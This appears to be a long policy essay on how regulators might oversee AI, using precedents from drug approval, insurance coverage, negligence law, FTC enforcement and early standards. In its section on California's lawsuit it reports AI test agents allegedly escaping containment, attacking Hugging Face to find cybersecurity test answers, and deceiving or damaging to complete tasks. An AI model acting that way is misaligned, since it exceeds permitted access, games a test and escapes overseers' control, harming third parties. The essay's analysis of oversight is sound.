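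Here u is what the system is worth to one user, i is the expected harm to that user, and e is the expected harm that one person's use does to each member of a population of N people. The symbol χ is the developer's own exposure to that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as anyone else's). A developer left to itself compares u − i only with χe, so it ignores nearly all the harm to other people.

An invented example shows how large the test should be. In a country of a million inhabitants, a test on 10,000 people would certainly reveal how harmful a system is. A test on 2,500 would have a 50% chance of revealing it, and a test on 100 would have a 10% chance. The regulator expects a loss of €100 per test user and values knowing the answer at €1 per inhabitant. A test on 2,500 people therefore costs €250,000 and has an expected benefit of €500,000, and no other size gives a larger expected net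 gain. A developer who puts the loss at only €50 per user would prefer to test on 10,000 people. By the regulator's estimate, that test would cost €1 million and bring a benefit of €1 million, leaving no net gain.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax or a liability rule, though simpler than a limit on test users, doesn't work well if developers honestly disagree with the regulator about the danger. A developer who expects no harm doesn't expect to pay for any. The regulator could charge optimists more to make up for this, but then every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A limit on test users avoids the problem because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will test with as many users as the limit allows. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before a wider release.

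In the model, the test always ends on time and the regulator always acts on the result. Medical agencies have had trouble with both, partly because most of their schemes put the product on general sale while the study is still running.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, to get drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner. A company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate, an early measure such as the size of a tumour, if the FDA considers that improvement "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

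Patients have gained a lot from early access. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that cancer drugs approved through the pathway had added 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. The FDA used the same pathway to approve early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib.

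Confirmation has often been slow. The US health department's inspector general reviewed the 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Confirmatory trials were still unfinished for 104 of them, and 35 of those had missed their original deadline, four by more than five years.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had become full approvals, after a median of 3.1 years, and 18% had ended in withdrawal, after a median of 3.8 years. Among the drugs that won full approval, those whose confirmatory trial was already under way at the initial approval took 2.8 years to get there, while the others took 5.6. An early start may not explain the whole gap, because a company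 may begin sooner with a drug it expects to succeed. Tibau and colleagues also found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish the process soonest, so they advise doctors and patients to treat a long delay as a warning. Only a third of the drugs that won full approval had been shown to prolong life.

The most disputed case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. The FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval because they found the evidence of benefit too weak. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three of the advisers then resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. It had until 2030 to confirm a benefit but abandoned the drug in 2024 without doing so.

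Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three withdrawals that companies have contested. The two under the old procedure took 11 and 30 months, and the one under the new procedure took seven.

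The 30-month case was Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. It went on sale in 2011, and its confirmatory trial failed eight years later, in 2019. The drug stayed on the market for another four years, until 2023.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years before 2014 to 3.2 years since. Part of that fall may not be real, because the slowest cases among recent approvals are still unresolved. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a slow case that ended this September, more than six years after the approval. The FDA withdrew its approval for one use of a lung cancer drug because a trial had not shown longer survival, but kept its 2025 approval for another use.

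### Conditions set by the payer

An insurer can impose similar conditions without changing a product's approval. Since 2005, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has paid for some treatments only if patients take part in an approved study or data collection. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found 27 such programmes, none with a clear timetable for a final decision.

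Under this scheme, patients go without coverage if nobody runs a study. In 2011 Medicare agreed to pay for home oxygen for cluster headaches, a very painful condition, but only for patients enrolled in studies. Nobody stood to earn much from oxygen, so nobody set up a study, and Medicare dropped the policy ten years later. A body that makes permission depend on a study should first check that somebody will run and fund it.

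The studies that do take place are useful beyond Medicare. *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) traced 556 publications to these studies, and clinical guidelines have cited about a third of the publications. Medicare can also use the scheme to widen access in steps. *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR* (Kelly, 2026) reports a June proposal to pay for a type of heart valve replacement in patients without symptoms if they join an approved study.

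Medicare set its strictest conditions of this kind on the new Alzheimer's drugs. In April 2022 it decided to cover drugs with only accelerated approval solely for patients in qualifying trials, and to require less evidence for drugs with ordinary approval (Citeline, *Medicare Alzheimer’s Decision Varies Evidence Mandate For Accelerated vs. Traditional Approvals*). Patient groups and members of Congress from both parties pressed it to relent. CMS (2023), the agency that runs Medicare, replied that it would broaden coverage of a drug on the same day the drug received ordinary approval. It did so in July 2023 for a second drug, lecanemab. Because CMS had said what evidence would change its decision, it could resist the lobbying without seeming to reject the drugs permanently.

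Germany gives some health apps a deadline to prove their benefit. Since 2020, its public health insurers have had to pay for apps on an official list, such as those for insomnia or back pain. An app without enough evidence can join the list provisionally for 12 months if its maker submits a study plan from an independent institute. The regulator can extend this period by up to 12 months, and an app that still has not proved a benefit must leave the list. M-sense, a migraine app, left in 2022. Insurers pay most when the evidence is weakest, because the maker sets its own price for the first year. That price has recently averaged more than €500, while negotiated prices have averaged less than half of that.

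In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and products to use. In 2022 it introduced early value assessment, which lets it recommend a product while hospitals collect the missing evidence, typically for about three years. In September 2023 it recommended nine AI programs that outline organs on scans before radiotherapy, provided that a professional checks the outlines.

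The same month, it declined to recommend AI for spotting possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, except in research. Hospitals that already used such software could continue as part of an evaluation. Early use is riskier for this software than for software that draws outlines, because a clinician can see a badly drawn outline but not a cancer that both she and the program have missed. The government had announced £21 million for AI imaging tools, including ones for chest X-rays, three months before this assessment.

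| Scheme | Studies finished | Time to a final decision | Withdrawn | Paid in the meantime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval, 1992–2021 | None outstanding for 174 of 278 approvals | Median of 3.2 years to full approval | 13% | Over $18 billion in 2018–21 for drugs with overdue trials | HHS OIG; Kaltenboeck and colleagues |
| Medicare, from 2005 | 32 of 116 by July 2023 | 4 to 13 years for the six programmes that ended | 2 of 27 | No total | Zeitler and colleagues; Janda and colleagues |
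| German health apps, 2020–24 | Due within 24 months | About two years at most | Fewer than one in six of 68 apps | About €234 million for all listed apps, proven or not | National association of health insurers |
| NICE early value assessment, from 2022 | First three-year periods ended in 2026 | About three years planned | Too early for a rate | No central fund; hospitals pay | NICE guidance |

A body that permits products before it is sure of them should expect some to fail. If none do, it is probably either refusing good products or keeping bad ones, so a low withdrawal rate does not mean that a scheme works well. In Tibau and colleagues' study, 23% of the 132 cancer approvals that reached a final outcome were withdrawn.

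### Why withdrawal is hard

A company often gains little by finishing its study. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and its confirmatory trial has a 40% chance of failing, which would end sales (the numbers are invented). After the trial, the company can expect to earn 60% of that, or $120 million a year, so each year of delay is worth about $80 million. Some companies hurry anyway, because a good result can increase sales. If the permission lapsed at the deadline, a company with an unfinished trial would earn nothing from the drug, so it would have a strong reason to finish.

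A study that starts late may also struggle to find participants. Few patients want to risk a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment typically falls once a drug is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 and required a further safety study, which had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients by late 2025. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug.

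People who depend on a product will fight to keep it, even if the evidence that it works is poor. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, and several patients later died of liver failure. The FDA skipped the usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that the maker stop shipping it. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk.

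The usual procedure would have given families time to comment and prepare, but it can leave a dangerous product on sale. Ocaliva, a drug for a liver disease, failed to show a benefit in its confirmatory trials in 2024. The FDA let the drug stay on the market while the agency considered more data. In 2025, after identifying further safety problems, the FDA asked the maker to withdraw it.

### Did Europe's exception lower the ordinary standard?

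The EU has granted conditional authorisations for medicines since 2006. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* lists four requirements: the known benefits must outweigh the risks; the company must be likely to supply full data later; the drug must meet an unmet need; and the value of immediate access must outweigh the risk of incomplete data. The authorisation lasts one year, after which the company must renew it.

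Companies were supposed to plan for this route from the start. Using documents and interviews, Hoekman and Boon (2019), in *Changing standards for drug approval*, found that regulators and companies never settled how much evidence was enough, and that most procedures did not follow a plan. The route became an option for drugs whose data were too weak for a standard approval, and established companies benefited most. The industry association EFPIA (2015) also calls it a "rescue option", and blames the complicated procedure and a lack of incentives to plan for it.

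The exception therefore made it easier to get a weakly supported drug onto the market. It is less clear whether it also lowered the standard for ordinary approvals. Bloem, Bot and colleagues (2022) found that cancer drugs with conditional approval started with less evidence than those with standard approval, but had similar evidence and clinical benefit once their approvals became standard. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups would also look alike if the standard had fallen for both. Only one of the 14 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer.

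Regulators also changed the conditions themselves. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) examined 69 obligations on 26 medicines and found that 39% of the obligations changed after authorisation. Some changes may have been sensible, for example if a trial had become impractical. But an annual renewal puts little pressure on a company that can expect a new deadline each time.

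An AI regulator could require firms to decide whether to take the conditional route before they have any test results. A firm whose system then failed the ordinary assessment would need new evidence to reapply, and could not ask for easier terms instead.

### Terms that would suit AI

Automatic expiry is the most useful term to copy, especially in the German form, where the law limits how often the regulator can extend the deadline. Medicare's conditions have no such limit, although a bipartisan Senate bill would have capped them at four years, according to Citeline's *Medicare Coverage With Evidence Development Mandate Expires After Four Years*. For AI, a year may often be long enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds two safeguards. It separates an "undetermined" result from a finding of no problems, so a firm cannot present an unfinished study as a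 favourable result. It would also make organisations keep a history of changes to their thresholds, so nobody can lower one unnoticed to get a better result.

Starting the study before permission is granted should be easier in AI than in medicine, because an AI developer can control who gets access and when. Suppose a developer wants to offer a tutoring program to 500 schools. It could give the program to 250 randomly chosen schools this year and the rest next year, and compare the two groups' exam results before the second group starts. The waiting schools would have little reason to drop out, since their turn comes next. A drug company loses this opportunity once any doctor can prescribe its drug.

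A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, which makes permission more useful because the regulator can withdraw it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on such a system, so that the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. But a sudden and complete stop may not last, as Elevidys showed. A regulator could first close the service to new customers, or to the uses with the worst results, and require the developer to keep an alternative available for the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests other steps short of refusal, including more tests, stronger safeguards and further training.

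Public buyers can also tie price to evidence. A hospital could pay half the price of an AI program at first and the other half only if the study confirms a benefit. Unlike the German insurers, it would pay less while the benefit was unproven.

### When the model changes or its weights are public

A drug usually stays the same during its trial, but an AI developer may replace its model several times. If a study takes three years and a new version comes out every six months, the results will be six versions out of date. The regulator could forbid changes until the study ends, but that would also delay security fixes and other improvements.

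A quicker solution is to compare each new version with the old one on stored cases. Suppose a study has shown that a program reads X-rays safely. The developer runs the new version on 5,000 X-rays from the study, and the two versions disagree on 150. Radiologists need to examine only those 150. If the new version is right about 110 of them and wrong about 40, it is better overall, but the regulator should still check whether the 40 include serious fractures that the old version found. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make and any change in how doctors respond to the program. A new version that explains its answers more persuasively may need another trial with real users, even if the answers are the same.

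Letting a permission expire or withdrawing it does little once an AI model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an irreversible release leaves no useful second stage, so the regulator must decide whether to allow it on the evidence available at the start. The regulator can improve that evidence by requiring the developer to provide access through its own servers for a period first, and to publish the weights only after the study is finished.

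### The FDA and devices that change

The FDA already has a procedure for AI medical devices that change after approval. The 2022 law that strengthened accelerated approval also let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on scans from new hospitals. It also assesses the risks and explains how it will test each change and what result the change must achieve. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan, such as use for a different disease, may need one. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

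As in a good conditional permission, the maker must commit to a pass mark before it sees the results, but the plan lacks most of the other terms. The device's approval has no expiry date, and the maker itself judges whether a change has passed, although FDA inspectors can examine its records. The plan also does not require a study of whether patients become healthier. The FDA can use other powers to order studies after a device is approved, but Hilzenrath reports that many such studies are behind schedule or overdue.

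In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected makers offer certain digital health devices without the usual authorisation while they collect and report data on how patients fare. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that the pilot works alongside ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes instead of for services.

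Payment by outcome limits what a useless product can earn. But people often seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would improve anyway, so the FDA will need a comparison group to know whether a device helped. The pilot also relies on enforcement discretion, which lasted decades for laboratory tests, so each permission should expire on a set date.

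## Acting on a harm before any rule covers it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's new reporting law did not cover the event, but by November the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI under older laws that do not mention AI. Authorities can often act without a written standard, because negligence law, bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and powers to recall or suspend a product all let them judge conduct after a harm.

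### When a whole industry is careless

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care. Judges usually start with what others in the trade do, which is little help if the whole trade is careless. The leading American case on this problem involved two tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard radio warnings and taken shelter, but these two had no working receiver. Although few tug companies supplied one, Judge Learned Hand of a federal appeals court held the tugs liable in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but a trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts ultimately decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap and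 reasonably reliable, so Hand could find the tugs at fault without first defining everything a well-equipped tug should carry.

In another case, in 1947, Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose that watching test agents day and night costs a developer $500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 4% to 1% (the numbers are invented). The expected saving is 0.03 × $50 million = $1.5 million, so the developer should pay for the monitoring even if none of its competitors do. If the chance fell by only half a percentage point, the saving would be $250,000 and the developer could reasonably do without.

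In a young field nobody knows P well, and a court has to estimate it after the harm has happened. In Helling v. Carey (1974), a woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma by age 32. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age has the disease. Washington State's supreme court found her doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. But the judges were looking at one injured patient, and routine testing also alarms healthy people. If 2% of healthy patients got a false alarm (again an invented figure), there would be about 500 for every real case.

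### Recalls and emergency suspensions

A negligence case also needs a victim who can afford to sue and can trace the loss. An agency with emergency powers can act sooner. NHTSA, for instance, can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if the car meets every written standard. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian, although nobody had defined how well such a car must drive. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

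Italy's data protection authority acted even faster against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy. It cited the breach, the lack of an age check, and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI closed the service there. In April the authority gave OpenAI a list of changes that would end the suspension, each of which it could check. They included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check. ChatGPT was back on 28 April.

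These powers suit products that people are already using. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so there was no product on the market to recall.

### The FTC's data-security cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has spent more than 20 years turning a general ban into expectations about computer security. Federal law forbids deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It also forbids unfair ones. Under a test Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if:

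1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC first acted against companies that had broken their promises. The drug company Eli Lilly had promised users of its patient reminder service that it would protect their privacy, but in 2001 it sent them an email that showed every recipient the addresses of all 669 subscribers. Lilly settled the following year. In 2005 the FTC went further, treating poor security as unfair in itself in a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a store chain that had left customers' card details unencrypted.

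By 2015 more than 50 companies had settled data security cases with the FTC, which condensed them into a guide with ten lessons, such as controlling access to data and requiring strong passwords. The FTC still had no general rule on data security, so a company that wanted more detail had to read the complaints against other companies.

The hotel group Wyndham objected to this. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers, and Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015. It held that Wyndham needed fair notice only of the statute, which requires weighing costs against benefits, and that after two break-ins the company had little reason to be surprised by the result.

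That reasoning works for flagrant cases. A company with middling protections can read 50 accounts of failure without learning how much security is enough. The FTC sometimes helps by publishing a letter explaining why it dropped an investigation. In 2015 it closed an investigation into Morgan Stanley, where an employee had taken clients' data, because the bank had sensible limits on access and had quickly corrected the one that failed. Letters like this are unusual in showing what an agency considers good enough.

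### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD was a small medical laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found the file in 2008. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013 and in 2016 ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

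In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair but threw out the order, because nobody could enforce it. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The FTC decides that LabMD's new programme lacks some measure and asks a judge to punish the company.
2. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include the measure, and LabMD's expert disagrees.
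3. The order does not mention the measure, so the judge cannot find that LabMD clearly disobeyed it. A judge who sided with the FTC would be adding a requirement and punishing LabMD for missing it at the same time.
4. The FTC could come back later with another measure, and the judge would end up managing the laboratory's computers.

The FTC had used similar wording since the Eli Lilly case in 2002. Nearly every company had settled, so no appeals court examined the wording for 16 years. Within about a year of the ruling, the agency changed its orders. From 2019, they specified measures such as yearly staff training, encryption and monitoring for intrusions, and required a senior manager to certify compliance.

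An authority should therefore name the act to stop or the measure to take. For AI agents in tests, the difference might look like this (the orders are invented):

| Too vague | Specific enough to enforce | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contain agents adequately | Run agents without cyber safeguards only on machines with no route to the public internet | Try to reach an outside website |
| Monitor agents closely | Alert a named employee within ten minutes if an agent contacts an unapproved address | Stage an escape |
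| Keep proper records | Store every agent's commands for two years where agents cannot alter them | Compare a sample with network logs |

A named measure can become outdated, so the order should let the company propose a substitute that protects people at least as well.

One private lawsuit from April 2026 contains both kinds of wording. A woman accuses OpenAI of feeding her stalker's delusions through ChatGPT. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency court order, asked the judge to cut off the man's account and make OpenAI check that he had not opened others. OpenAI could do both in an afternoon. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also wants OpenAI to "implement safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs", a requirement that would invite the same dispute between experts as in LabMD.

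### California's case against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's figures: about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, about 700 of them joined the attack, and they took about 17,600 hostile actions. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

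The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they sometimes deceived people or did damage to complete a task. The state says OpenAI still removed protections for its experiments and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

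California argues that OpenAI owed the public constant monitoring and a test environment strong enough to contain such models. It bases these duties largely on OpenAI's own assurances, including its published safety framework. As with Eli Lilly, the authority can judge a company's conduct against its promises when no standard exists. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, a weakness SB 53 shares. The state's second claim, public nuisance, avoids this problem because it depends on danger to the public, regardless of what the company promised.

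*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company's spokesperson added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The tugs' owner could also point to common practice in its industry. California's claims are not for negligence, so Hand's ruling does not decide them, but by his reasoning a shared problem is still a poor excuse if an affordable precaution was available.

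The court will have to determine whether better safeguards were feasible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These changes suggest that at least some improvements were feasible. But California courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier fault, because companies might then be afraid to make them.

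The lawsuit has already made public the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has tested either account, and the sworn evidence is still to come.

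By 4 August, 15 attorneys general from other states had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This was a useful early step, and an authority can take it within days, before it has any view of what the company should have done.

The fines are unlikely to matter much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each. The court could count differently, for example by the number of people a false promise reached. The state's more important requests are that OpenAI give up profits and change how it works, and it will need to say precisely what should change.

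Four days before the state sued, four non-profits asked the same court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on one of the laws the state also used. A ban on further development would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and a judge hearing a dispute about business practices is poorly placed to make it.

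### The FTC and the European Commission

The FTC has also used its general powers to investigate AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands.

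Deception is probably the easier case to make, since the FTC can compare the marketing with the incident records. To show that the July tests were unfair, it would have to identify an injury to consumers, and the most direct victim was another company, Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's customers could hardly have avoided the intrusion. The FTC should weigh their injury against what OpenAI gained by testing with weak containment, which is much smaller than the benefit of testing itself.

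Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents. Still, a broad power lets officials choose their targets, and a company that had broken no specific rule would find it hard to prove that officials chose it for political reasons.

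The EU has a specific law, but it may not cover tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Its questions concern the July break-in and an Anthropic model that got into three other organisations' systems.

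Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to OpenAI's experiment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to describe the experiment. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape is not planned. However, the Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks that may come from their "development", and this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

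The Commission could avoid part of the dispute by asking how the companies control models they already sell. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could begin this month and lead to fines. If the companies contest the Commission's reading in court, a final ruling could take years, and legislators may be able to clarify the exemption sooner.

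### Slow cases and borrowed templates

Courts took more than four years to settle the tugboat case, and the LabMD ruling came ten years after the discovery of the leak. California sued within four months of the break-in, but a judgment about the experimental models of July 2026 may come after people have stopped using them.

Harms also become cases partly by luck. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI. A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing, and a gradual harm has no date on which anyone could sue. An authority that learns only from cases will know most about sudden harms with identifiable victims.

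Most cases end in a settlement, which can keep the facts hidden and still influence other companies. In 2012 Facebook settled with the FTC and agreed to run a privacy programme for 20 years, with regular outside assessments. The assessors found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that a developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. By then, other companies had accepted similar programmes.

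If OpenAI settles with California, its competitors will probably copy the terms, because following them would look like reasonable care. Those terms would be based on one kind of accident at one company and on what its lawyers were willing to accept. The state could limit the harm from copying them by publishing an agreed account of what happened, explaining why it chose each measure, and setting a date to check whether the measures have prevented further escapes.

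## Writing the first standard without fixing early practice in place

Companies copy a competitor's settlement when they have nothing better to follow. Once an oversight body publishes a standard, companies have to follow it, and legislators, auditors and insurers start to build on it. That is much of the point of a standard, but it also makes mistakes in the first version hard to correct. In four American precedents, the first rule was hard to change because other laws cited it, first approvals became templates, organisations had spent money on compliance, or incumbents had helped decide what it would measure.

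### Credit ratings and the laws that cited them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against a bond if "nationally recognized" agencies rated it safe. The SEC's staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, but for three decades no law defined "nationally recognized". A new agency needed customers to be recognized, but it couldn't attract them without recognition.

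Congress reused the category in the 1980s to decide which mortgage securities and company bonds some investors could hold, and the SEC reused it in 1991 for money market funds. This meant they didn't have to write a separate test of safety each time, but together these rules made many investors depend on the rating agencies, regardless of how good the ratings were.

The credit rating agencies judged the energy company Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

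In July 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. The agencies had to find a substitute for each reference, and the SEC did not change the original rule for brokers until December 2013. It was still removing references from a rule on securities trading in June 2023. If Enron's collapse was the point when the evidence began to count against relying on ratings, the rule for brokers stayed in place for another 12 years. Removing the references also had little effect on the market, where the same three rating agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

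### Hip implants and their ancestors

When Congress told the FDA to review medical devices in 1976, thousands were already on sale. A new device could take a quick route to market if it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. For the riskiest types, Congress meant this to be temporary, until the FDA either required a full review or decided that the type was less dangerous. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a timetable for these decisions by the end of 1995. Ten years after that deadline, the FDA still had not made the decision for metal-on-metal hip implants.

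In 2005 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, without requiring DePuy to test it in patients first. In 2013 Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices, including designs that surgeons had stopped using. A maker could cite different earlier devices for different features, even if nobody had tested those features together.

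Australia's national registry of joint replacements showed early failures of DePuy's hip implant in 2007, while the United States had no such registry. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after surgeons had put it or a closely related model into about 93,000 people. About one in eight needed another operation within five years. DePuy's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to American patients. The FDA began requiring full applications for this type of hip in 2016, 40 years after the original law and nine years after the Australian warning.

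Comparing each product only with its predecessor allows quality to decline unnoticed. Suppose a regulator cannot detect a decline of 5% or less, and each new product is 5% worse than the last. After ten generations, the newest performs about 60% as well as the first (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), although every comparison looked acceptable. Statisticians who study drug trials call this "biocreep". Regulators can avoid it by comparing every product with the same reference.

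In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the FDA's 510(k) route. The FDA kept it, and most of the AI devices it has authorised came to market that way.

### Password rules and the money spent on them

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote advice on choosing passwords. He recommended mixing capitals, numbers and symbols, and changing passwords regularly. Burr had wanted to study real passwords but could not get them, so he relied partly on a paper from the 1980s.

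People responded by making small, predictable changes to their passwords, such as replacing a 1 at the end with a 2. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina tested thousands of old accounts and found that, given a previous password, they could work out a later one within seconds for about 41% of them. NIST reversed the advice in June 2017, and Burr told the Wall Street Journal that summer that he regretted much of what he had done.

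By then, companies had built the rules into their software, staff training and audit checklists. A manager who dropped regular password changes risked failing an audit, whereas keeping them only annoyed the staff. If 10,000 employees each spend five minutes on a new password four times a year, they lose more than 3,300 hours, but no department is charged for that time. Twelve years after the North Carolina study, the payment card industry's 2022 standard still called for many companies to change passwords every 90 days if they used no other protection.

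### Privacy notices and the companies that favoured them

In 1998 the FTC looked at about 1,400 websites and found that only 14% of the commercial ones told visitors anything about what they did with personal data. That year AOL, Microsoft, IBM and other companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance. Its members promised to post privacy notices and give customers some choice, and argued that this made a law unnecessary. The FTC agreed in 1999 to give self-regulation more time.

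A year later, 88% of sites in a random sample posted some information, but only about 20% even partly met the FTC's broader criteria, which included security and access to one's own data. The FTC then asked Congress for a law, but a new chairman dropped the request in 2001. The least demanding part of the original programme, posting a notice, survived. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial sites to post a privacy policy, and much of the world came to treat clicking "I agree" as consent.

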